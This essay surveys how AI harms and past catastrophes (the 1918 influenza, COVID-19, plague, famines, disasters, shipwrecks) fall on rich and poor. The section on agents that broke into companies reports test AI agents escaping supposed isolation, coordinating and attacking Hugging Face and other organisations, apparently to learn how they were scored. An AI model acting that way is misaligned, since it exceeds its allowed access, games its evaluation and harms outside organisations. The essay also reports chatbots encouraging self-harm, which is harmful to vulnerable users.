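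AI also harms children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving minors. The main harm to the child was sexualisation in 316 incidents and sexual exploitation in another 131. They caution that these counts reflect what reaches the news, and that slower harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely do.

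Two of the best-known cases come from a poor town and a wealthy one. In 2023 pupils in Almendralejo, in one of Spain's poorest regions, made fake nudes of female classmates and shared them in group chats. A court later put 15 of the pupils on probation. The same year, girls at a high school in Westfield, a wealthy New Jersey suburb, learned that fake nudes of them were circulating. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how parents organised, and how a 14-year-old victim and her mother founded a charity and lobbied Congress. New Jersey made malicious deepfakes a crime in 2025. Wealth didn't protect the Westfield girls, though it probably helped them to be heard. But police had not recovered any of the Westfield images, and in that respect the girls in Almendralejo got further.

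### Cloned voices and fake investments

A fraudster can clone a voice from a short recording, which is often available on social media. In one Canadian case, a caller posed as the lawyer of a couple's son, imitated the son's voice and asked the couple for legal fees. A French interior decorator sent $850,000 over 18 months to fraudsters who used fake pictures to pose as Brad Pitt.

The sums lost to AI-related investment fraud suggest that many victims had savings. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites FBI figures for 2025, when about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioned AI. The losses came to $632 million, or roughly $144,000 per complaint. This average probably overstates the typical loss, since a few people lose very large amounts and people with small losses may not complain. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest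 that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a local body that handles consumer complaints.

Most of the money is therefore likely to come from people who are at least comfortable. They may not be hurt most, because someone who loses her only $2,000 may miss the rent, while a millionaire who loses $144,000 does not. Losses are hard on retired people at any level of savings, because they can't easily earn the money back. Companies can usually absorb the loss. In 2024 an employee of Arup, an engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after fraudsters faked his colleagues on a video call, and the firm said its finances were not affected.

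### Chatbots and self-harm

Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old American who talked for months to a character on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and then killed himself. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health harms among teenagers.

Such cases are a tiny part of what chatbots deal with. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this figure, along with OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded as they should, to all US chatbot users. They estimated that people sought support over suicide or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million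 and 4 million of them. The rate of bad responses fell from about 60% to a third, but their number rose because the number of these conversations tripled. The estimate is rough, especially since it treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT, and it counts bad responses rather than deaths.

Nobody has broken these figures down by income. People who can't afford a therapist may rely on chatbots more, which would put the poor at greater risk. But in a 2025 survey, 35% of US adults under 50 said they used AI for mental health support at least once a week, so the users can't all be poor. A well-off family can pay for treatment but may not notice the danger.

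### AI agents that broke into companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites, which does not mean they broke in.

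The known victims were organisations, and at least one of them, Hugging Face, had staff who could detect the attack. It disclosed the attack three days after it ended, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and outside investigators had published reports by the end of August. By contrast, thousands of Dutch parents were still waiting for further damages years after their government resigned.

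These incidents suggest that present AI harms don't only affect marginalised people. They are weak evidence about whom more capable agents would harm, since the agents reached these targets through tests their developers had set up. A small hospital or a town council might not have noticed the same intrusion, and the people who rely on it would then have borne part of the harm.

### What the AI Incident Database counts

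Most attempts to count such cases use public catalogues like the AI Incident Database. This database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Contributors send in cases, mostly from news stories, and editors review them. Richards and colleagues analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and sorted the victims into eight groups.

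The public was harmed in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable individuals in 34%. "The public" means people doing something they could not opt out of, such as walking down a street, visiting a hospital or dealing with a government office. Users had chosen the product. Vulnerable individuals were harmed because of a protected characteristic, such as race, or because poverty or age put them at greater risk. The other groups were employees, organisations, famous people, nature, and "participants", who encountered the AI while doing something else, such as applying for a job.

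The three percentages add up to more than 100 because one incident can harm several groups. When a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gave racist answers, it harmed both its users and members of minorities who never used it. One person can also belong to two groups. A schoolgirl counts as vulnerable because she is a child, and as a member of the public because she can't avoid going to school.

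The 34% figure is therefore a share of incidents, not of victims, and one entry may cover a single car crash while another covers thousands of families. The "vulnerable" group also includes rich children and wealthy pensioners whom fraudsters target for their age. *AI for All* (2024) comes closer to the critics' claim. It classified 189 of 551 entries in the same database as problems of diversity and inclusion, with race a factor in 78 and gender in 60. This is good evidence that discrimination is common among reported incidents, but it doesn't give a rate of harm.

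### Which victims get a response

The database's editors also label reports that contain a response to an incident. They had hoped to collect official statements from the companies and agencies responsible, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5 of the 163 labelled reports were such statements. The rest mostly recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or comments companies had given to journalists.

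Organisations seemed to get fuller responses than individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, but it opened an inquiry within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation. The comparison covers a few cases, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative. The quick investigation of the Hugging Face attack fits the pattern. Individual users did better where a regulator already had power over the company.

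Incidents could draw public outcry even when there was no known company to blame. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, mostly deepfakes, but these made up 29% of the incidents with a response. Harm by government agencies drew much less reaction, and Richards and colleagues found only one response in that group, about the changes Detroit's police made after wrongful arrests. Fake nudes of schoolgirls led to new laws, whereas most people wronged by the police or welfare offices had to go to court. Some of this difference may come from which reports the editors happened to label.

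### How an incident reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must capture the report, and the case must fall within the database's scope.

Their example of a harm missing from the database is a credit model that marks down people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. An applicant learns only that the bank refused her, so she may not realize she was harmed. If she suspects unfairness, she will probably blame the clerk. The only record may be in the bank's files. No applicant has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer, and no journalist hears about it. If a local newspaper prints the story, the database's contributors, who mostly read English,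 may miss it. An editor may also decide that a long series of refusals isn't an incident. Eventually the bank replaces the model, and nobody outside the bank learns what it did.

Disadvantages at each step compound into a much larger one. Suppose a harm to an articulate American has an 80% chance of passing each of the six steps, and a harm to this borrower has a 40% chance. The American's case would reach the database 26% of the time (0.8⁶) and the borrower's 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶), a 64-fold difference.

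Famous cases can appear in the records more than once. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that groups news articles automatically and may treat reports more than four days apart as separate events, so a lawsuit that newspapers cover for months can become several entries.

### Where the entries come from

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the May 2024 version of the AIAAIC Repository, another public catalogue. Three countries accounted for about 60% of its 905 entries: the United States for 46.9%, the United Kingdom for 6.5% and China for 5.9%. India had 21 entries and the United Kingdom 59, though India has about twenty times as many people. Any greater use of AI in the United Kingdom surely doesn't fully explain that difference.

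Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that its main sources were American and European news outlets. Its coverage therefore depends heavily on what a few people read. Reporting is also voluntary. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) notes that India has no general AI law that could require reporting, and that voluntary databases under-report failures in critical infrastructure.

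### What data would do better

These databases can show that a kind of harm exists and give a minimum number of cases, but not whether the harm falls more heavily on the poor, because they record neither the victims' incomes nor how many people the same system treated correctly. A lack of entries from a poor country is not evidence that AI does little harm there. Including the missing cases would probably make present harm look more unequal than it does in the databases, but nobody knows by how much.

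Companies are unlikely to fill the gap voluntarily. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies report to the US securities regulator. Of the 1,901 incidents they could match, the companies had reported fewer than 2%. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of technical failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Fraud was often missing too, because the victim usually bears the loss, not the platform that carried the advertisement. Three-quarters of the original 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the regulator, so better company reports would still miss most cases.

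New laws will make the records only a little more complete. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few leading developers and mostly catastrophic harm. A tenant wrongly rejected by a scoring program will not appear in any of these reports.

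US regulators require crash reports for self-driving cars, and the industry publishes estimates of the miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues used these to estimate that incidents fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, although the total number of incidents nearly doubled. They could not estimate a rate for wrongful arrests after face recognition because nobody knows the number of searches.

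The equivalent for welfare, credit and tenant screening would be the number of people each system scored, how many it refused and how many won on appeal, broken down by income and area. Developers and agencies already hold much of this information, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse it while it stays internal. Victims of deepfakes, fraud and chatbot harm often find the experience too private to report, so random surveys that also record income would work better, if researchers ran them in poor countries and in local languages.

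## Who died in past pandemics, famines and disasters?

In most catastrophes with good records, poor people died at higher rates than rich people. The gap ranged from slight to enormous, and in a few cases it disappeared or reversed. These events are the best available evidence on who would die in a catastrophe short of extinction.

### Influenza in 1918, country by country

In March 2020 the singer Madonna called COVID-19 "the great equalizer". Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg (2021), in *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*, point out that social historians once wrote much the same about the 1918 influenza. The historians' evidence included anecdotes about the King of Spain, who fell ill, and Prince Erik of Sweden, who died at 29.

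*Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (Murray et al., 2006) used death registers from every country that kept good ones during the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 to calculate excess mortality, the deaths above the number expected in normal times. Excess mortality varied more than 30-fold, from about 0.25% of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8% in the Central Provinces of India. Income per head explained a large part of the variation.

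Murray and colleagues estimated that a virus like the one in 1918 would have killed 62 million people in 2004, 96% of them in the developing world. That share is high partly because most people live there, but the estimate also implies a higher death rate, about 1.1% of the population compared with about 0.2% in rich countries. It assumes that the link between income and deaths in 1918 still held at the much higher incomes of 2004. According to CIDRAP's *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson thought the estimate was "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion" for the developed world, where it implied a third of the 1918 death rate.

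The difference between India and Wisconsin doesn't show that money protected individuals, because the two places also differed in climate, government and much else. Figures from within one city are better evidence. In Bombay, now Mumbai, the influenza killed 61.6 of every thousand lower-caste Indians and 8.3 of every thousand British residents, according to The Conversation's *1918 flu pandemic killed 12 million Indians*. Ian Mills, who studied the Indian epidemic in the 1980s, gave a rate of about 19 per thousand for higher-caste Hindus, so the gap between lower and higher castes was larger than the gap between higher-caste Hindus and the British.

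### Class and race within countries in 1918

Basco, Domènech and Rosés (2021), in *Unequal Mortality during the Spanish Flu*, compared Spanish deaths by occupation in 1918 with the average for 1911 to 1917. Deaths rose by 69% among people in low-income work (farming and mining), by 62% in the middle group and by 29% among professionals and people who lived off rents. The rise was largest among miners, at 102%, and smallest among those living off rents, at 19%.

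These percentages measure increases over each occupation's normal death rate, so they can understate the gap in extra deaths. Suppose 12 per thousand labourers and 9 per thousand professionals die in an ordinary year. Increases of 69% and 29% would then mean about 8.3 extra deaths per thousand labourers and 2.6 per thousand professionals, a ratio of more than three to one. Age differences, however, may exaggerate the gap. Deaths more than tripled among Spaniards aged 25 to 34 but rose by less than 40% among those over 55, and Basco and colleagues warn that rentiers were probably older than other people. Some of the rentiers' apparent advantage may have been immunity acquired in earlier epidemics.

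*Social Class and Excess Mortality in Sweden During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Bengtsson, Dribe and Eriksson, 2018) could account for age better because it used individual records. It linked Swedish death records to the 1910 census for people aged 30 to 59 and compared death rates before and during the pandemic. Mortality rose by about 80% for men and 70% for women. Among men, low-skilled workers had the largest increase and farmers the smallest, but white-collar men did not do statistically significantly better than skilled manual workers. Bengtsson and colleagues concluded that income and living standards could not be the main explanation, because better housing and food should have made the increase shrink steadily from the lowest class to the highest.

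The timing of infection may explain some of the irregularities. *1918 pandemic morbidity* used a survey of Bergen, Norway, to compare illness in households with small and large apartments. Poorer residents fell ill more often in the first wave, in the summer, and richer ones more often in the deadlier second wave that autumn. A mild case in the summer may have protected people in the autumn. *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States* (Økland and Mamelund, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found that Black Americans fell ill and died less often than White Americans from September to November 1918, though those who did fall ill were more likely to die. 1918 was the only year of the twentieth century in which Black Americans had lower influenza mortality than White Americans. The leading explanation is again protection from earlier infection, but Økland and Mamelund regard the reasons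 as unsettled.

Lower immunity could also raise a minority's death rate. Mamelund (2001) found high death rates in Norwegian areas with many Sami, the Indigenous people of the far north, even after allowing for wealth and crowding. He thinks the Sami probably had less immunity to influenza, a disadvantage that also contributed to the far larger loss of life in the Americas after 1492.

Mamelund and colleagues pooled 46 estimates from 35 studies of the 1918 and 2009 influenza pandemics. People of the lowest social status had 1.4 times the odds of a bad outcome compared with people of the highest status. If 10 in every 100 well-off people had such an outcome, 13 or 14 in every 100 poor people would. The outcomes include infection and hospitalization as well as death, so 1.4 is not an estimate of the gap in deaths, and the results varied a great deal. The estimate still suggests that the class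 gap within a country was usually much smaller than the gap between the richest and poorest countries.

### COVID-19

In official death counts, COVID-19 appeared to hit rich countries harder than poor ones. Ferreira, Sterck and colleagues (2021), in *Death and Destitution*, compared 145 countries up to 15 December 2020, when almost nobody had been vaccinated. They converted reported deaths into years of life lost and found that the loss per head rose sharply with national income. One reason is that people aged 65 or over make up 20% to 25% of the population in some of the richest countries and 3% to 4% in the poorest. But losses also differed widely between countries with similar incomes. Brazil lost roughly a thousand times as many years of life per head as Thailand, which was about equally rich.

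Extreme poverty, by contrast, rose most in poor countries. Ferreira and colleagues compared the World Bank's growth forecasts for 2020 from before and after the virus spread. They estimated that the difference pushed about 2,570 of every 100,000 people below $1.90 a day in low-income countries, and fewer than 30 in high-income ones. But when they used higher poverty lines for richer countries, up to $21.70 a day, the increase in poverty was no longer linked to national income. Which countries suffered more therefore depends partly on whether being poor by a rich country's standards counts as much as being unable to buy basic food.

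Many countries also failed to record most of their COVID-19 deaths. In 2022 the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, against about 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Lower-middle-income countries had 53% of the excess deaths and roughly 43% of the world's people. High-income countries had 15% of both. Low-income countries had only 4% of the deaths and about 9% of the people, but their death figure comes mostly from modelling because few of them register deaths reliably. India had the highest estimate of any country, at 4.7 million, and its government rejected that figure.

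Excess deaths still don't account for age. Andrew Levin and colleagues (2022) used antibody surveys to estimate how many people in developing countries had caught COVID-19. They found that an infected person there was about twice as likely to die as an infected person of the same age in a rich country. The overall proportion of infected people who died was similar, however, because developing countries had younger populations.

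An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that in a rich country the virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of the rest, and that in a poor country both risks are twice as high. Suppose also that 20% of the rich country's population is over 65, compared with 4% of the poor country's. If everyone were infected, 1.08% of the rich country's population would die and 0.59% of the poor country's. The poor country would lose about half as many people per head even though infection was twice as deadly there at every age. The crude death rate is the right measure for counting deaths, but the age-specific rate is a better guide to how poverty affects a person's chances of survival.

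Within rich countries, the risk of dying of COVID-19 varied greatly with education and race. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality in Sweden* reports that Swedes aged 25 to 64 with little education were about 4.5 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the better educated. They were already 3.3 times as likely to die of other causes, so the pandemic widened an existing gap. The gap was smaller among the elderly. In the United States, Justin Feldman and Mary Bassett (2021) calculated that if every group of adults had died at the same rate as White university graduates in 2020, there would have been 48% fewer COVID-19 deaths overall and 71% fewer among racial and ethnic minorities.

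Covid-19 vaccines then gave rich countries an advantage that no country had in 1918. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines would have saved 45% more lives in low-income countries that year if each country had vaccinated the targeted 20% of its people.

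### Plague

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague that reached Europe in 1347, killed roughly a third to a half of the population, and perhaps more. The best evidence on death rates by rank comes from England. Manor court records show losses of 40% to 60% among peasant tenants on many estates. Bishops' registers of new priests appointed to vacant parishes suggest that about 45% of parish clergy died. The Crown held an inquiry whenever someone who held land directly from the king died, and the historian J. C. Russell used these inquiries to calculate a death rate of about 27% among such landholders.

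By these figures, a great landholder was about half as likely to die as a peasant, but the comparison is rough. The Crown's records cover mostly adult men, and some clerical vacancies arose because priests resigned or moved. Priests also visited the dying, so their losses may reflect exposure more than poverty. Even the landholders' 27% death rate in 1349 was more than four times that of lower-caste Hindus in Bombay in 1918.

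Some historians think plague killed all ranks alike, citing deaths among the elite. Others point to evidence that it was more likely to kill people already in poor health. Sharon DeWitte and James Wood (2008) examined skeletons from a London cemetery opened for Black Death victims. People whose bones showed signs of earlier ill health had been more likely to die than their healthier neighbours, though the difference was smaller than in ordinary times. The poor had probably been less healthy, so this could have produced a class gap in deaths even if rich and poor were equally exposed.

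The gap between rich and poor also changed over the centuries. Neil Cummins, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda (2016) studied 920,000 London burials between 1560 and 1665. Each of the four great plagues raised deaths to five or six times their usual level, but the toll in the wealthy central parishes fell markedly from one to the next. Northern Italy does not fit this trend. Guido Alfani finds that plague there had become largely a disease of the poor by the sixteenth century, but that the epidemic of 1630 killed rich and poor alike.

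### Famine and the ability to buy food

The gap between rich and poor is widest in famines. The economist Amartya Sen explained why in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). In his account, people starve when they lose their entitlement to food, meaning their ability to obtain it through what they own, grow, earn or can claim from the state. A farmer's entitlement collapses if the crop fails, and a labourer's can collapse while the shops are full if food prices rise much faster than wages.

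Sen's main example was Bengal, then under British rule, where a famine killed between two and three million people in 1943 and the following years. He calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending, the loss of rice imports from Burma, a cyclone and hoarding pushed prices up. The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943.

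In a survey of victims of the 1943 Bengal famine, Sen found that landless labourers, fishermen and transport workers became destitute far more often than sharecroppers and peasants with land. If a farm labourer's wage rises by a quarter while the price of rice quadruples, a day's work buys only 31% as much rice as before, and a family that had spent most of its income on food cannot survive on that for long. A sharecropper who is paid with part of the harvest loses nothing from the same change in prices. Fishermen and boatmen also suffered because the army had removed boats from the coast to keep them from the Japanese. In Calcutta the authorities supplied cheap rice to workers in essential industries, and most of the people who died on the city's streets had walked in from the countryside.

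Peter Bowbrick and other critics argue that Sen relied on bad crop statistics and that the shortage of rice was much larger than he thought. Ó Gráda also gives more weight to the shortage, and to a government that put the war first. The size of the shortage matters a lot for preventing famines, since cash relief works poorly if there isn't enough food to buy. It matters less for explaining who died, because a severe shortage would also have priced out the landless first.

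In the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions, access to food depended on political standing, as it had depended on wages in Bengal. The state took grain from the villages to supply the cities. The peasants who grew the food starved, while an ordinary factory worker with an official right to urban rations was much safer.

### Earthquakes, storms and heat

Matthew Kahn (2005) studied deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had about as many disasters as poorer ones but far fewer deaths. By his estimate, a country of 100 million people whose income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000 would suffer 764 fewer disaster deaths a year. Derek Kellenberg and Mushfiq Mobarak (2008), however, found that deaths from floods, landslides and storms first rose with income and then fell. They suggest that people in a growing economy may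 accept more risk, for example by moving to jobs in crowded cities on the coast.

Two earthquakes in 2010 show how much preparation can matter. Haiti's earthquake in January had a magnitude of 7.0 and killed at least 100,000 people by the lower estimates. Chile's in February had a magnitude of 8.8, releasing about 500 times as much energy, and killed around 525. Chile had enforced strict building codes for decades. Income doesn't explain the whole difference, since the Haitian earthquake struck close to a crowded capital and the Chilean one began offshore.

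Wealthy countries can still lose many people to dangers they have not prepared for. The 2003 heatwave killed roughly 70,000 people in Europe, most of them old. Joan Brunkard and colleagues (2008) identified 971 people in Louisiana who died because of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, nearly half of them 75 or older. In New Orleans, Black adults died at 1.7 to 4 times the rate of White adults of similar age.

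### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

Poorer people usually had higher death rates when researchers compared people of the same age in the same place. This was true of Swedish workers in 1918, Swedes with little education in 2020, Bombay's lower castes, Black residents of New Orleans, and probably English peasants in 1349. The known exceptions among these cases, Black Americans in the autumn of 1918 and the Italian plague of 1630, both come from epidemics.

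A country's income is a less reliable guide to its death rate. It works well for the 1918 influenza and for earthquakes, but poorly for COVID-19 unless one adjusts for age. Rich countries have older populations, so a danger that mainly kills the old will kill more people per head there. A danger that kills young adults, as the 1918 virus did, removes that difference. The critics' opponents would therefore have to explain how a catastrophe kills before assuming that most people in the Global South would die at a higher rate than people in Europe.

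The size of the gap varies even more than its direction. In the Bengal famine, people with a secure salary in Calcutta were nearly safe from starvation, while whole families of labourers died. In 1349 more than a quarter of England's richest landholders died. Money protected people best when it could buy what others were dying without, such as rice or a sound building, and least when a new disease spread quickly and no treatment worked. This interpretation rests on a handful of events, many of which historians chose to study because they were unusual.

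Wealth did not fully protect people in any of these epidemics. Deaths rose by 19% even among Spain's rentiers, the group with the smallest increase.

### Did the survivors become more equal?

A catastrophe can kill more of the poor and still leave the surviving poor better off. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that large reductions in inequality have nearly always followed one of four kinds of violent shock: wars that mobilised whole societies, revolutions, the collapse of states, and very deadly pandemics. His main example of a pandemic, the Black Death, killed people but left fields, ploughs and houses intact. Labourers became scarce and land plentiful, so landlords had to compete for workers and tenants. Over the next century the real wages of unskilled English workers roughly doubled, and Alfani's work on Italian tax records shows that the richest tenth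 lost control of 15% to 20% of all wealth.

Other evidence suggests that survivors' gains depended on who held power afterwards. English landowners tried to use the law to stop wages rising, in 1349 and again in 1351, and largely failed. Stuart Borsch argues that in Egypt a military elite that collectively controlled the land kept rents high, irrigation works decayed for lack of labour, and the surviving peasants gained little. Alfani found no lasting fall in inequality after the Italian plague of 1630, even though it killed a comparable share of the population in many cities. By then rich families used legal arrangements to keep estates whole, whereas the deaths of 1348 had split many fortunes among several heirs. He also warns that an epidemic can reduce measured poverty merely by killing the poor, without making any survivor richer.

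Some critics object to Scheidel's larger claim that peaceful reform rarely reduces inequality much. Income inequality fell across most of Latin America in the 2000s without a war or plague. Scheidel replies that such declines have been modest and easy to reverse.

By his own account, a pandemic has to kill a very large part of the workforce to raise wages for long, and modern pandemics have not killed that many. Forbes put the combined wealth of the world's billionaires at $8 trillion in March 2020 and $13.1 trillion a year later. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 added 121 million person-years of extreme poverty in the first year of the pandemic.

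## When does wealth protect people in a disaster?

Money or rank saves lives in a disaster when people have time to use it, when it gets them somewhere safer, when their supplies don't run out along with everyone else's, and when staff, guards and suppliers keep doing their jobs. One missing condition can make the others useless. A rich family's private plane can't save them if their roof collapses while they sleep, or if the pilot has gone home to look after his own children. These conditions help explain why money protected people much better in the Bengal famine than in the Black Death.

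### Time to act

The Titanic sank 2 hours and 40 minutes after it hit an iceberg in April 1912. The Lusitania sank 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in May 1915. Both were British liners carrying about 2,000 people, and about two-thirds of the people on each ship died.

Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, compared who survived on the Titanic and the Lusitania. Their baseline was third-class passengers aged 35 or over travelling without children, whom they expected to have the worst chances. Kluger's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* reports that first-class passengers had a 43.9% better chance of survival than this group on the Titanic and an 11.5% worse chance on the Lusitania. These are almost certainly differences in percentage points. By the British inquiry's count, 62% of first-class, 41% of second-class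 and 25% of third-class passengers survived on the Titanic. On the Lusitania, the raw rates for all three classes were between about 35% and 40%.

Even on the Titanic, a more expensive ticket did not always improve a passenger's chances. Among women, 97% survived in first class, 86% in second and 46% in third. Among men, the figures were 33%, 8% and 16%. Second-class men had the lowest survival rate, perhaps because more of them obeyed the order to let women and children go first.

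Frey and his co-authors think that people on the Lusitania acted on impulse, which favoured the young and strong, whereas people on the Titanic had time to return to the usual rules about who goes first. A simpler explanation is that first-class cabins were closer to the lifeboats. Over two hours, stewards could wake first-class passengers and lead them up a few stairs, while third-class passengers had to find their own way up from the lower decks. Being close to the lifeboats mattered less on the Lusitania because the ship leaned so far over that the crew could not launch them all, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* notes.

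Two ships are too few to separate these explanations. Kluger points out that the Lusitania's passengers were travelling in wartime, felt a sudden explosion instead of a slow scrape, and knew what had happened to the Titanic. *Every man for himself* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board. If time restores social rules, women's survival should improve relative to men's when a ship sinks slowly, but the study found no such difference between ships that sank in under half an hour and ships that took longer. Women clearly survived at a higher rate than men on only two of the 18 ships, one of which was the Titanic. The study did not test whether slow sinkings favoured the upper classes, so the evidence for that still comes from the Titanic and the Lusitania.

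Time to escape also depends on warnings, which individuals usually can't buy. In January 2025 a fire broke out above Altadena, near Los Angeles, shortly after six in the evening. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials did not tell the town's west side, its historically Black part, to leave until after three the next morning. Nearly all of the 19 people who died were there. Many were old or disabled and would have especially needed an early warning.

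### A refuge that money can buy

The New York Times estimated from mobile-phone data that about 420,000 people left New York City in the spring of 2020 as COVID-19 spread. That was around 5% of residents, but the richest neighbourhoods lost 40% or more of theirs. People with a second home, or a job they could do from anywhere, could reduce their exposure by moving.

A refuge only protects people if the disaster doesn't reach it. A large nuclear war would leave few such places, according to a 2022 study led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Xia and her colleagues used a climate model to simulate temperature, sunlight and rainfall for several amounts of soot. From the results, they estimated harvests and fish catches and calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year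 after the war.

The largest modelled war between India and Pakistan would produce 47 million tonnes of soot. Its weapons would kill 164 million people directly, and 2.5 billion would have no food by the end of the second year. A war between the United States, its allies and Russia would produce 150 million tonnes of soot, kill 360 million people directly and leave 5.3 billion without food by the end of the second year, out of a world population of 6.7 billion in the model. The table shows the change in food calories in the second year compared with 2010, if countries stopped trading food and people ate half of the grain they now feed to animals.

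| Country | India–Pakistan war (47 million tonnes of soot) | US–Russia war (150 million tonnes of soot) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −79% | −99% |
| United Kingdom | −72% | −94% |
| France | +11% | −99% |
| Russia | −89% | −99% |
| China | −82% | −100% |
| India | −18% | −65% |
| Pakistan | −16% | −84% |
| World | −37% | −77% |

Rich countries don't do well in this model of nuclear war, mainly because so many are far north, where a drop in temperature ruins crops. India loses less because it is warmer. The model leaves out bombed roads, radioactive soil and all other local effects of the explosions, so its figures for India and Pakistan are not forecasts of what a war would do to them.

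The main exception among rich countries is Australia. Wheat would provide about half of its calories if trade stopped, and the modelled wheat harvest falls only slightly or even grows. New Zealand would also do better than most. People with money and the right passport could move to Australia more easily than others if they went before the war. Xia and her colleagues expect refugees from Asia and elsewhere to try to go there afterwards. Their model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which might hurt Australian farms even in good weather.

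The model assumes that countries stop selling each other food, so its results don't show that money would be useless. After the India–Pakistan war in the table, the world could still feed everyone if people ate all the grain now used as animal feed, wasted nothing and shared the food equally. They probably wouldn't share it equally, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when there was plenty of food for everyone. Any exporter still willing to sell would presumably sell to the highest bidder, and within each country the poor would be priced out first, as they were in Bengal. In the US–Russia war, most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive. Money might help determine who survived, but only if the people holding the grain still accepted money.

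### Supplies that don't depend on the stricken system

During the Los Angeles fires, the property developer Rick Caruso hired private firefighters to protect his shopping centre in Pacific Palisades. They brought their own water, and the centre survived while nearby hydrants ran dry. Caruso's money protected the centre because the trucks could fill up somewhere the fire had not reached. If water had failed across all of California, the firefighters would have had only what was already in the trucks.

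Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, studied a much wider failure, in which electricity grids stop working worldwide and industry stops with them. They name four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms, coordinated cyber-attacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people are afraid to go to work. Repairs could be slow, since large power transformers take one to two years to make.

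Moersdorf and colleagues used present-day data on maize, rice, soybeans and wheat to estimate how yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, as well as on climate and soil. They then reduced those inputs to what farmers would have without industry. In the first year, farmers still have diesel and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and average yields fall by between 15% and 37%, depending on the crop. Once these run out, farmers use draft animals and manure, and yields fall by between 35% and 48%. In central Europe and some other heavily industrialised farming regions, the loss reaches 75%.

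Africa loses least, about 26% on average over the two phases, while North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and 48% afterwards. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a disaster does the most damage in poor countries, because farmers who can't afford fertiliser don't depend on it.

Africans could still have less to eat than Americans after a smaller percentage loss. A field that yields 10 tonnes a hectare and loses 48% still produces 5.2 tonnes, while one that yields 2 tonnes and loses 26% produces about 1.5. North America also has much more grain per person to begin with, and many African countries import part of theirs. The results for Africa are the least certain, because much of the data is missing there and the model predicts low yields poorly. The model may understate losses in rich countries because it leaves out seeds. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers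 buy each year from companies that would also have lost power.

Stored supplies protect people only until the supplies run out, and the world's food reserves would normally last only four to seven months. A household with a generator and a full cellar would be better off than its neighbours for a while, but after that it would depend on the same harvest as they did, or on its ability to take a larger share of it.

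### People who keep doing their jobs

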